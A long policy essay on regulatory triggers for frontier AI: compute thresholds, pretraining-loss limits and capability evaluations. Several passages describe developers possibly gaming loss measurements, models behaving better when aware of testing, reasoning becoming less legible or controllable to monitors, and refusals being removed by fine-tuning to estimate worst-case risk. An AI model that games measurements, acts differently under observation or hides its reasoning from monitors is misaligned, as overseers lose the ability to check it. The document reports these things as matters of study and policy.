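An automatic formula would avoid the nineteen-month wait and the need to win a vote each time. But a legislature would have to write a value of g into the law, when the best estimates run from 2 to 50. If the threshold falls by a factor of 3 each year, a tenfold safety margin lasts 23 months if the true rate is 10, and ten months if it is 50. If the threshold instead falls by a factor of 10 each year and the true rate is 3, after three years it is 37 times lower than necessary and burdens people who pose no danger.

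None of these laws has a formula for adjusting compute thresholds. The only automatic adjustment in Anthropic's framework applies to revenue. At 3% inflation, $500 million becomes about $530 million in two years, while the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 4 and 2,500. Inflation is the easiest of these quantities to index because statisticians already publish an agreed measure of it, and no such measure exists for g.

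An official can respond to a surprise such as a new training method. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organization, warned in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) that numerical thresholds are particularly likely to become obsolete. Its remedies include a clause that states the law's purpose, regular reviews, and an official with the information and expertise to update the number. The purpose clause matters because the official can use it to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. Even with a perfect yearly review, a threshold that is right on January 1 is ten times too high by the end of December if g = 10.

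Allowing amendment by regulation also avoids the wait for a new statute. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* distinguishes a statutory definition, which a legislature enacts, from a regulatory one, which an agency issues. Legislatures in California and New York chose statutory definitions, which kept them in control of whom the law burdens but made the definitions slower to correct.

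A test of the developer's size doesn't depend on g. It can leave a small company outside the law however capable its models become, which appeals to startups but weakens protection against misuse. A revenue test can also miss a rich company. A hypothetical developer with $3 billion from investors and no product yet could train a model with 10^27 FLOP and owe only SB 53's lighter duties, because it had no revenue in the previous year. Anthropic's alternative test of $1 billion in research spending would cover it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an earlier federal draft from June 2026 gave revenue more weight by applying a revenue test to frontier developers in general, while the state laws apply one only to large frontier developers.

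### How many models cross each line

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would cross fixed and frontier-relative thresholds up to 2028. They began with 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models, and worked down from the total compute available for AI. They assumed that this total grows about 4.1 times a year, an average of the historical growth of training compute (6.3 times) and another analyst's projection (3.4 times) that gives the projection three times as much weight. They also assumed that developers use 40% of the total to train models released in 2025 and 2026, and 30% for those released in 2027 and 2028, with the largest training run taking between 5% and 50% of that share.

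They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes in roughly the historical proportions. Models within a factor of ten of the largest receive about 90%, those in the next factor of ten about 9%, and so on down. A program filled each size range with random models until the compute ran out, and repeated the process 1,000 times. The medians, with 90% intervals for the last year, are:

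| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total so far | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total so far | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model, new that year | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 (7–35) |

On these medians, roughly 48 new models would meet the EU's threshold in 2028, compared with 15 for a frontier-relative one. Kumar and Manning suggest that the steady number of models under a frontier-relative threshold may suit an agency with limited staff.

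The number of models stays steady largely because of the forecast's assumptions. Suppose the largest training run uses a share *s* of all training compute, and models within a factor of ten of it use 90% and average *a* times its compute. Then there are about 0.9/(*a* × *s*) of them, whatever the total compute. If *s* is 0.16, the middle of the forecast's range on a logarithmic scale, and *a* is 0.39, the average for models spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the answer is about 14. So the forecast shows that a frontier-relative threshold would cover a constant number of models if the industry stays as concentrated as it has been. If many more companies train models near the frontier, the number will rise.

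As a check, Kumar and Manning ran their method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside the 90% interval. This gives only limited support, because they had fitted the method to data that included those years and some intervals are wide. For 2021, the median estimate was nine models within a factor of ten of the largest, with an interval of 5 to 34, and the actual count was 19. The database also leaves out obscure models, so the counts are probably too low, especially far below the frontier. The counts could overstate or understate regulatory workload, because they include foreign models that never reach the EU or US market but omit companies that modify another company's model and may acquire duties of their own.

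Epoch AI's figures agree fairly well with the forecast so far. In April 2025 it counted about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. In October the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts put only a few above 10^26, in line with the forecast of 3 to 11 by the end of that year. Epoch AI projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, compared with Kumar and Manning's 24, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Growth at a constant percentage rate between those dates would give about 105 at the end of 2028, which is above Kumar and Manning's median but well inside their interval.

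All these counts rely partly on guesses about closed models. When a developer publishes no details, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark performance. A developer with unusually efficient methods may appear to have used more compute than it did, and the count of models above a threshold will be too high. This error is most likely for models that achieve a great deal with little compute, which are the models that matter most here.

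### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly agree that compute is a poor measure of danger. In *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, Pistillo and colleagues, like Heim and Koessler, want to use it only as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. They argue that a high threshold spares universities and small companies because large training runs are expensive. They add that any such threshold needs a way to update it.

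The alternative is to test every model for dangerous capabilities. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written in response to criticism of SB 1047, argues that this would ruin many startups and require thousands of evaluations of models that obviously pose no risk. It argues that other simple filters, such as the number of users or demonstrated impact, are worse because they track performance less closely and often can't be measured until a model is released. The essay recommends that regulators test each new generation of models and, if they find nothing dangerous, raise the threshold slowly.

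Critics reply that compute thresholds miss some risky models. The law firm Cravath (2026) points to distillation and mixture-of-experts designs as ways to obtain similar capabilities, and therefore similar risks, with far fewer FLOP. Newsom had raised a related objection to SB 1047, asking whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and compute or on its actual risks.

Capability tests that follow a threshold can clear a large model that turns out to be harmless, but nobody is obliged to test a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. A rising threshold is therefore reasonable for finding a capability when it first appears, usually in one of the largest models, but unsuitable for controlling it two years later. Transformer concedes in a footnote that there are long-term reasons both to raise and to lower thresholds, and leaves the question open. Kumar and Manning likewise think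 the choice depends on whether a model is risky because of the absolute amount of compute behind it or its position relative to the frontier.

For help with a biological weapon, a model's absolute ability seems to matter most. A model that can give such help is as useful to a terrorist in 2028 as in 2026, even if better models exist by then. The best argument for no longer restricting the capability is that defenses may have improved in the meantime. Frontier models are the natural place to look for dangers that nobody has seen yet. A legislature could set two compute thresholds, one that rises over time for broad safety testing of new models and one that falls for a short list of known dangers. For the known dangers, it could also replace the compute threshold with capability tests or a limit on pretraining loss.

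### Where a falling line leads

The problem with a falling threshold is that it eventually covers many people. With g at 10, a threshold that starts at 10^25 FLOP, or about 53,000 A100 chips running for a week, covers anyone with 5,300 such chips after one year, 530 after two and 53 after three. Kumar and Manning's historical data give some idea of how quickly the numbers grow. By the end of 2023, four notable models had used more than 10^25 FLOP, 19 more than 10^24 and 54 more than 10^23, and the last figure is surely an undercount. Many of those newly covered would be universities and small firms with no safety staff. The duties would have to get lighter as the threshold falls, or the regulator would have to accept that many people ignore them.

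The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that accepts this drawback. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher and colleagues propose that a coalition led by the United States and China prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train and would fall in the monitored range. Owners of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in facilities open to monitoring.

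The draft also restricts research that makes AI training more efficient. It is the only design intended to reduce g instead of adjusting the threshold to it. If a research ban cut g from 10 to 2, a tenfold safety margin would last 3.3 years instead of one. The limit on large runs should also help reduce g if, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the benefits of the most valuable methods appear only at scale.

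Enforcing a limit on research is much harder than counting chips. A large training run needs a building and a great deal of electricity, but a new training method may begin as a few pages of mathematics and a test on a handful of chips. Governments would have to monitor researchers as well as data centers, and decide which papers to forbid. Developers could also still adopt methods published before the ban, so they would continue to get more from the same compute for some time after the treaty took effect.

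## Training records released by developers: compute and pretraining loss as yardsticks

Developers of closed models treat training compute as a trade secret, so outsiders who count models above 10^26 FLOP are partly guessing. In late 2026 Anthropic revealed that most of its recent models took less compute than people had assumed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI published the pretraining loss of their models back to 2023 or earlier. OpenAI also proposed that developers agree not to cross certain limits on loss for a time, but Anthropic objected to relying on those limits.

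### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many took far less. McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). California's SB 53 also counts those stages, so the figure can fairly be compared with the law's threshold.

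McCandlish said "most" and gave no figures for individual models, so the strongest ones may have exceeded 10^26. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs from chip and price data, replied to backslashN that the statement is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10^26. Nesov had earlier guessed 3 × 10^26 for the mid-sized Opus 4 models and now thinks that was much too high. If other analysts made the same mistake, the forecasts of 24 to 30 models above 10^26 around the start of 2027 are also too high.

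FLOP is also not a fully uniform unit, because the operations it counts can use numbers of different precision. Chips calculate faster with less precise numbers, and Nesov notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one. A developer that ran the same Rubin chips at full speed for three months would therefore report 4.4 times as much compute in the 8-bit format as in the 16-bit one.

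Under SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is. Most of the duties in both laws fall on the developer, so Anthropic is still covered if it has trained even one larger model. A rival with equally efficient methods and no larger model would be outside both laws. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish cited an incident involving Hugging Face as an example of what a 10^26 rule alone fails to cover. McCandlish also said that Anthropic's preferred threshold of 10^25 might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

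Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, went further the same day. By 机器之心's account, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any single training run, even with no limits on its research. Compute would still be perhaps its most important resource, but much of it would go into experiments and synthetic training data. If Kaplan is right, regulators can't count on leading developers crossing the 10^26 threshold, and a regulator who looks only at the final run will miss much of the compute used to develop the model.

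backslashN called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, because such plans assume that a dangerous model needs a cluster too big to hide. Nesov answered that it depends how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Suppose Anthropic's Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the methods of 2026 cut that to a third. Matching it would still take 10^26, or about 10,000 A100 chips running at full speed for a year, which is hard to conceal. The treaty drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ban training runs above 10^24, a hundred times lower, so the disclosure weakens it much less than it weakens the American state laws.

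### What pretraining loss measures

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Its loss on a test text of T tokens is

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1))

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 40% has a loss of 0.92, and one that gives it 50% has a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e^L, so "log-perplexity" and loss are the same number.

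On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the case for using pretraining loss as a yardstick. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most other AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. Loss sums up many abilities in one number, doesn't max out the way benchmarks do, and may give early warning of abilities nobody has tested for. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, which Pachocki considers potentially risky.

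The post proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", as quoted in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior. Pachocki concedes that laboratories' figures are hard to compare, that loss is far removed from any test a regulator could act on, that it does not capture progress made after pretraining, and that nobody knows how low it can go.

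OpenAI measures loss on a fixed set of its own code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 0.761, and an unreleased model from the same month scored 0.732. Pachocki says groundbreaking results in mathematics began at about 0.76, and he expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.7.

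Anthropic's losses fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, its strongest released model, and 0.225 for an internal model from November 2026. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic and OpenAI each use their own test data and units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. The figures therefore do not mean that Anthropic's models are three times better than OpenAI's.

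The way a model divides text into tokens also affects its loss per token. GPT-3 used about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, according to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Suppose one model splits a page into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, for a total of 225. Another predicts the page equally well, with the same total loss, but splits it into 200 tokens, so its loss per token is 1.125. A rule restricting models with a loss per token below 1.0 would stop the first model and allow the second. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this particular problem.

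### Why loss began to fall faster

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. It used the 13 models since GPT-3.5 and left the unreleased one out of the fit. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 gives METR's range for the speedup as roughly 4 to 10 times.

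The ratio is high partly because the earlier line is so flat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at predicting text than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. Over the full four years from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by 0.229, or 0.057 a year, and the recent pace is only 2.7 times that. The measurement is also open to doubt, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and admits that the test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

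Many observers attribute the speed-up to the use of AI in AI research. If they are right, the training compute needed for a given capability will fall even faster as these AI systems improve, and every fixed compute threshold will become outdated sooner than past rates suggest.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, has a duller explanation and thinks METR should have included it. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together. Once OpenAI had solved its problems, it could apply all the delayed improvements at once, on chips that it had not been using fully for pretraining. gw doesn't insist that this is true, but calls it the hypothesis to beat. On this reading the fast decline is a one-time correction.

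Anthropic's data help a little in choosing between the two explanations. Its loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview in April 2026, then at a rate of 0.043 a year to the internal model of November. This doubling overstates the change, because an internal model appears on the chart months before it would have been released. A backlog at OpenAI can't explain a speed-up at Anthropic, but a general doubling would still leave most of OpenAI's sevenfold jump unexplained. Pachocki also expects a possible avalanche of pretraining advances "as soon as 2027", which would be an odd date to give if it had already begun. The backlog therefore probably accounts for much of the break in OpenAI's curve.

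In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of comments that began in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's scores on a broad capability index started rising about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. This may be because Anthropic scaled up reinforcement learning later. That explanation wouldn't apply to a similar gap in pretraining loss, because both companies measure it before reinforcement learning starts.

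### Three objections to a limit on loss

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool and shares Pachocki's aim of preventing AI from improving itself without human oversight, but objects to using loss as the basis of a limit.

One is that loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compares it with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. 机器之心 gives these figures for four OpenAI models, to which the last column adds a hypothetical limit that forbids any loss below 0.89:

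| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index | Does it break a limit at 0.89? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | No |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | No |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Yes |

The limit would block GPT-4.5 but allow o3, which scores 12 points higher. The later training behind the reasoning models o1 and o3 raised their index scores by up to 22 points, while the loss barely changed. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

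Kaplan also thinks developers could make their loss look worse with almost no downside. They normally lower the loss near the end of pretraining by shrinking each adjustment to the weights, and they could change how they do this. They could also add a second training objective, or test the model on text in a format it isn't used to. None of these changes has to weaken the model that comes out of reinforcement learning, and customers don't pay for low loss. By contrast, a developer that wanted a worse score on a capability index would have to sell a worse product or lie about it, and auditors are more likely to catch a lie.

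Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describe an extreme case in which a model never outputs the letter Z. The model gives Z a probability of zero, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, however capable it is. That trick would be obvious, but they expect subtler ones. To detect these, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. It would be hard to tell whether some changes were deceptive. For example, a company may start training its models to predict several tokens at once because that works better, and the usual loss may then get worse without any intent to deceive.

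Developers usually want high benchmark scores, so they may train on the test questions. A loss limit gives them the opposite incentive, to keep the test text out of their training data. Keeping the test secret would therefore matter less than making sure the developer tried its best on it.

The remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining could make AI more dangerous. A developer at the limit would train a smaller, cheaper base model with much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, each with its own tasks and rewards. If an environment rewards the wrong behavior, intense training reinforces it. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

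Kaplan's new evidence comes from an automated audit of four Claude models that went through later training together. The score for misaligned behavior was 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, then 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. The stronger the pretrained model, the better it behaved in the audit. However, Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, and such awareness may improve a model's behavior only during tests. Four models are too few to separate the two explanations, and Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary.

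There is also evidence on the other side. Developers monitor models partly by reading the reasoning the models write before answering. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing any reasoning, which leaves less to read. It also found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra somewhat less legible, and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 can control its written reasoning on request better than earlier models. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors will get stronger too, and on balance considers unrestricted reinforcement learning the greater risk. The argument that developers would shift their effort is convincing, but whether the shift would make their models less safe is still mostly conjecture.

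### What a limit would delay

The AI Futures Project judges that a limit on loss would be "good, but less good than other pacing proposals". Larsen and colleagues analyze a simple version, in which companies train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They think a third party could easily build a shared test set. They are more worried that existing pretrained models may already be so good that reinforcement learning alone could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter AI despite the limit.

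They also worry that, during a limit, researchers would keep finding better methods that nobody may use in a large run. This unused progress could leak to others or let a company catch up quickly once the limit ended. At METR's recent rate, a six-month limit would leave OpenAI with an unused improvement of 0.078, about as large as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The first model past the limit would arrive at least six months late, but later ones might hardly be delayed. Larsen and colleagues still consider such a limit worth having unless the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the delay did good. They would support it more strongly if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods.

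A limit of this kind postpones a capability's first appearance but, unlike withholding a model's weights, doesn't lengthen the interval between that appearance and the capability's release without restrictions. The same is true of the delay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30. The company postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Defenders gain six weeks before the new capability exists, but if the companies behind open-weight models keep working at their usual pace, they'll be six weeks closer to matching it when it arrives.

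### Several measures together

Anthropic would instead keep loss as an early warning and also track three other things: a capability index for the finished model, tests of how well the model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, including how much of the work humans still oversee. Both companies have agreed to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's, who could test models before release. Kaplan also supports waiting some days between finishing a new model and using it for AI research.

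How a rule combines the measures could matter as much as which ones it includes. Suppose a limit applies to any model with a loss below 0.89 *or* an index above 140. Of the four OpenAI models in the table, it would cover GPT-4.5, o1 and o3 but not GPT-4o. If the limit applied only to models that met both conditions, it would cover none of the four. With "or", a developer gains nothing by making a model's loss look worse if its index is still above 140, but a false alarm on either measure can delay a harmless model.

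*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) argues for giving at least as much attention to how much of model development AI does, and to whether monitoring is improving, as to measures of performance. These first two factors matter for deciding when to slow down, but they are harder than loss to turn into a number that a law could use.

### Whether loss would age more slowly than compute

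If a new method halves the compute needed to reach a loss of 0.76, a compute threshold must be halved to cover the same models, while a loss threshold of 0.76 can stay where it is. A regulator using a loss threshold therefore doesn't need to know how fast training is becoming more efficient. The threshold also still works when developers use better training data, as long as the data improve prediction of the test text. A threshold set in April 2026 at Mythos Preview's loss of 0.250 would have covered Fable 5.1 (0.248), Opus 5.5 (0.243) and Fable 5.2, regardless of how much compute was used to train them.

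Improvements after pretraining make a loss threshold less effective over time, and the OpenAI figures allow a rough estimate of how fast. GPT-4.5 was mainly a larger pretrained model than GPT-4o; its loss was 0.028 lower and its index score 10 points higher. OpenAI released o3 eleven months after GPT-4o, with nearly the same loss but a score 22 points higher. At 10 points per 0.028, the later training raised the score as much as a 0.062 drop in loss would have. To keep capability at GPT-4o's level, a regulator would have had to move the limit from 0.904 to about 0.966 in under a year, most of the way back to GPT-3.5's loss. This estimate shows only the approximate scale of the effect, because it relies on one pair of models and assumes a linear relationship between loss and index score.

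A compute threshold would also have missed most of that gain, because reinforcement learning then used little compute compared with pretraining. Improvements at any stage of training make compute thresholds less effective, while only improvements after pretraining weaken loss thresholds. Loss thresholds should therefore stay effective for longer, provided loss is measured honestly. This advantage would have been small from 2023 to late 2025, when nearly all of OpenAI's progress came after pretraining, and large in 2026. But a binding limit would push developers back toward reinforcement learning and give them a reason to report a worse loss, and nobody has yet observed how developers behave under such a limit.

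Compute is still easier to estimate before training starts. A regulator has to forecast loss from smaller experiments or wait until the model exists.

Neither compute nor pretraining loss shows whether a model poses a particular danger. OpenAI's figures measure how well its models predict OpenAI's own code, and a model trained mostly on virology could do badly on that test and still help someone make a pathogen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A legislature that wants to restrict help with biological weapons therefore can't know in advance which loss corresponds to that ability, and someone has to test models for it directly.

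## Capability measurements: how long a test result stays valid

A capability trigger covers a dangerous model however little compute was used to train it, but only if the test shows what the model can do. A test result describes what the model did on a particular day, with the tools, instructions and compute that the testers gave it. The same model, with unchanged weights, may do much more with better tools or more compute.

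### What a finished model can still gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) put such gains on a common scale in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Their compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, where C is the compute used to train the model and C′ is the training compute an unimproved model would need to perform as well as the improved one. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times more compute to train, so the gain was at least 20.

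| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on some tests | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times higher |
| Scaffold that makes the model an agent | over 10 on a coding test | none | about 80 times higher |
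| Second model that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 times higher |

If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold a year, a gain equivalent to 20 times more compute is worth 2.7 years of algorithmic progress. The gain was also cheap to get, because GPT-4's training compute cost an estimated $50 million and a fine-tuning run at 0.1% of that would have cost $50,000, which many more people can afford.

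Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other researchers' papers rather than running experiments, so they have little confidence in any single estimate. Most of the gains also apply only to particular kinds of task. The figures are now out of date as well, because developers already train their models to use tools and to reason at length, and an attacker can't get those gains again. Any further gain has to come from something the developer or the tester left out.

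### Larger budgets and better scaffolds

Evaluators now commonly express a model's ability as a time horizon, a method METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times human experts on each task and fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the experts' time. The horizon is the expert time at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, though the model may finish them much faster.

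Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, applied the method to offensive hacking, using 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with ten million. The study also found that the best models' horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, horizons take ten months to rise from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, so a test that stopped at two million tokens would have underestimated what an attacker who paid for ten million could do by ten months of progress.

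The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular found the same effect on their own private hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models released before November 2025 gained relatively little from very large token budgets, while newer ones kept improving. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at two million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could put it over a trigger it had seemed well below. Even at 50 million tokens, the average attempt cost about $10, though a full evaluation needs many tasks and several attempts at each. The evidence covers only hacking, and AISI notes that METR's results suggest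 the effect may not extend to all software engineering.

Irregular also proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. A model that costs $10 per attempt and succeeds 30% of the time has a cost per success of about $33. It would not meet a trigger that requires a 50% success rate, although an attacker who can keep trying would find it very cheap to use.

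Better scaffolds are a less reliable source of gains. METR runs most of its tests in two general scaffolds: ReAct, a simple loop of actions and results, and Triframe, in which copies of the model propose and rate possible actions before the agent takes one. In February, METR (2026) tested whether commercial coding products get more out of the models, as skeptics suspected. It ran Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-5 in Codex, the product each company had optimized for its own models. To account for chance, METR compared the scaffolds across many random samples of the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

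METR admits that its versions of the two products were rough, and their makers design them mostly for work with a person who checks in. Still, the comparison makes it less likely that testers with a decent general scaffold are missing a large gain, though it is weak evidence about specialized scaffolds. The researchers who found flaws in Chrome with a mid-tier open-weight model used a system built for that purpose, and a tester worried about hacking would have to try such systems too.

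### Testing what others could make of open weights

Anyone with a model's weights can also train it further, so before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested what a capable attacker might turn the model into. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. The researchers used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to remove the model's refusals, and then to make it as good as possible at biology and hacking.

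For biology, they trained the model to search the web and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. The trained model scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of four tests and lower on the other three, and it remained worse than human experts at correcting protocols. In outside tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model that was already available.

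For hacking, the team trained the model on 264 practice challenges, which barely helped. The model also failed every simulated network attack unless given hints. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management or giving up too early, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively as an agent. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching open-source code on their own machines, but on a live system each failure could alert the defenders.

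According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety advisory group concluded that even this version did not reach OpenAI's "High" level in either field. In biology, High means giving novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat.

This is a much better basis for releasing weights than a test of the model as published, which mainly shows how often it refuses. But it measured only what OpenAI could achieve in mid-2025. Wallace and colleagues say that more data, elaborate scaffolds, or further pretraining on the biology texts OpenAI had filtered out might have produced a more dangerous model. If someone finds a better method in 2027, OpenAI can repeat the test but can't withdraw the weights. Wallace and colleagues also point out that when each release is compared with the open models already available, a series of releases could reach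 a dangerous level through small increases in capability.

### Setting the trigger below the dangerous level

Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start at a lower level of capability than the one considered hazardous. The gap should be at least as large as the improvement expected before the next test. If time horizons double every d months, tests take place every m months, and D is the dangerous horizon, the trigger should be no higher than

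D / 2^(m/d)

Suppose a regulator decides that a hacking horizon of 24 hours is dangerous and tests a developer's best model every six months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a doubling time of 4.7 months, which the institute estimated in February 2026. The expected gain between tests is then 2^(6/4.7), or 2.4-fold, and the trigger belongs at 9.9 hours. If the developer's best model measures 9.8 hours in January, its successor should still be just short of 24 hours in July. Other doubling times and test intervals give these triggers for the same 24-hour danger level:

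| Doubling time | Test every 3 months | Test every 6 months | Test every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 18.5 hours | 14.3 hours | 8.5 hours |
| 4.7 months | 15.4 hours | 9.9 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 3 months | 12 hours | 6 hours | 1.5 hours |

The doubling time is easy to get wrong. In November 2025 AISI still estimated it at eight months. A regulator who relied on that figure would have set the trigger at 14.3 hours. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a developer just below that trigger would have reached 24 hours after three and a half months, two and a half months before the next test. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than even the 4.7-month trend predicted. Progress also comes in jumps. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that the longest horizon METR had measured on software tasks rose from about five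 hours to about 12 in the two and a half months between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. That single release would have used up the whole six-month margin, although both measurements are uncertain.

A margin for progress alone is also too small. If testing the model and putting safeguards in place takes another two months, the trigger in the example falls to 7.4 hours. If the testers allow two million tokens and attackers will pay for ten million, the Lyptus result implies dividing the trigger by another 3.4, which gives 2.2 hours. The estimates of how long the tasks take people may also be wrong. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that METR's doubling times moved by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis. However, it also found that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.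 This error cancels out if the regulator defines the danger level on the same tasks. If the danger level comes from somewhere else, such as the time a real attack takes, allowing for the error lowers the trigger to just under one hour.

If all these allowances proved unnecessary, the safeguards would start 22 months before the model became dangerous, and developers would have good reason to object. Using ten million tokens in the initial test would remove eight of those months and cost perhaps a few dollars more per attempt.

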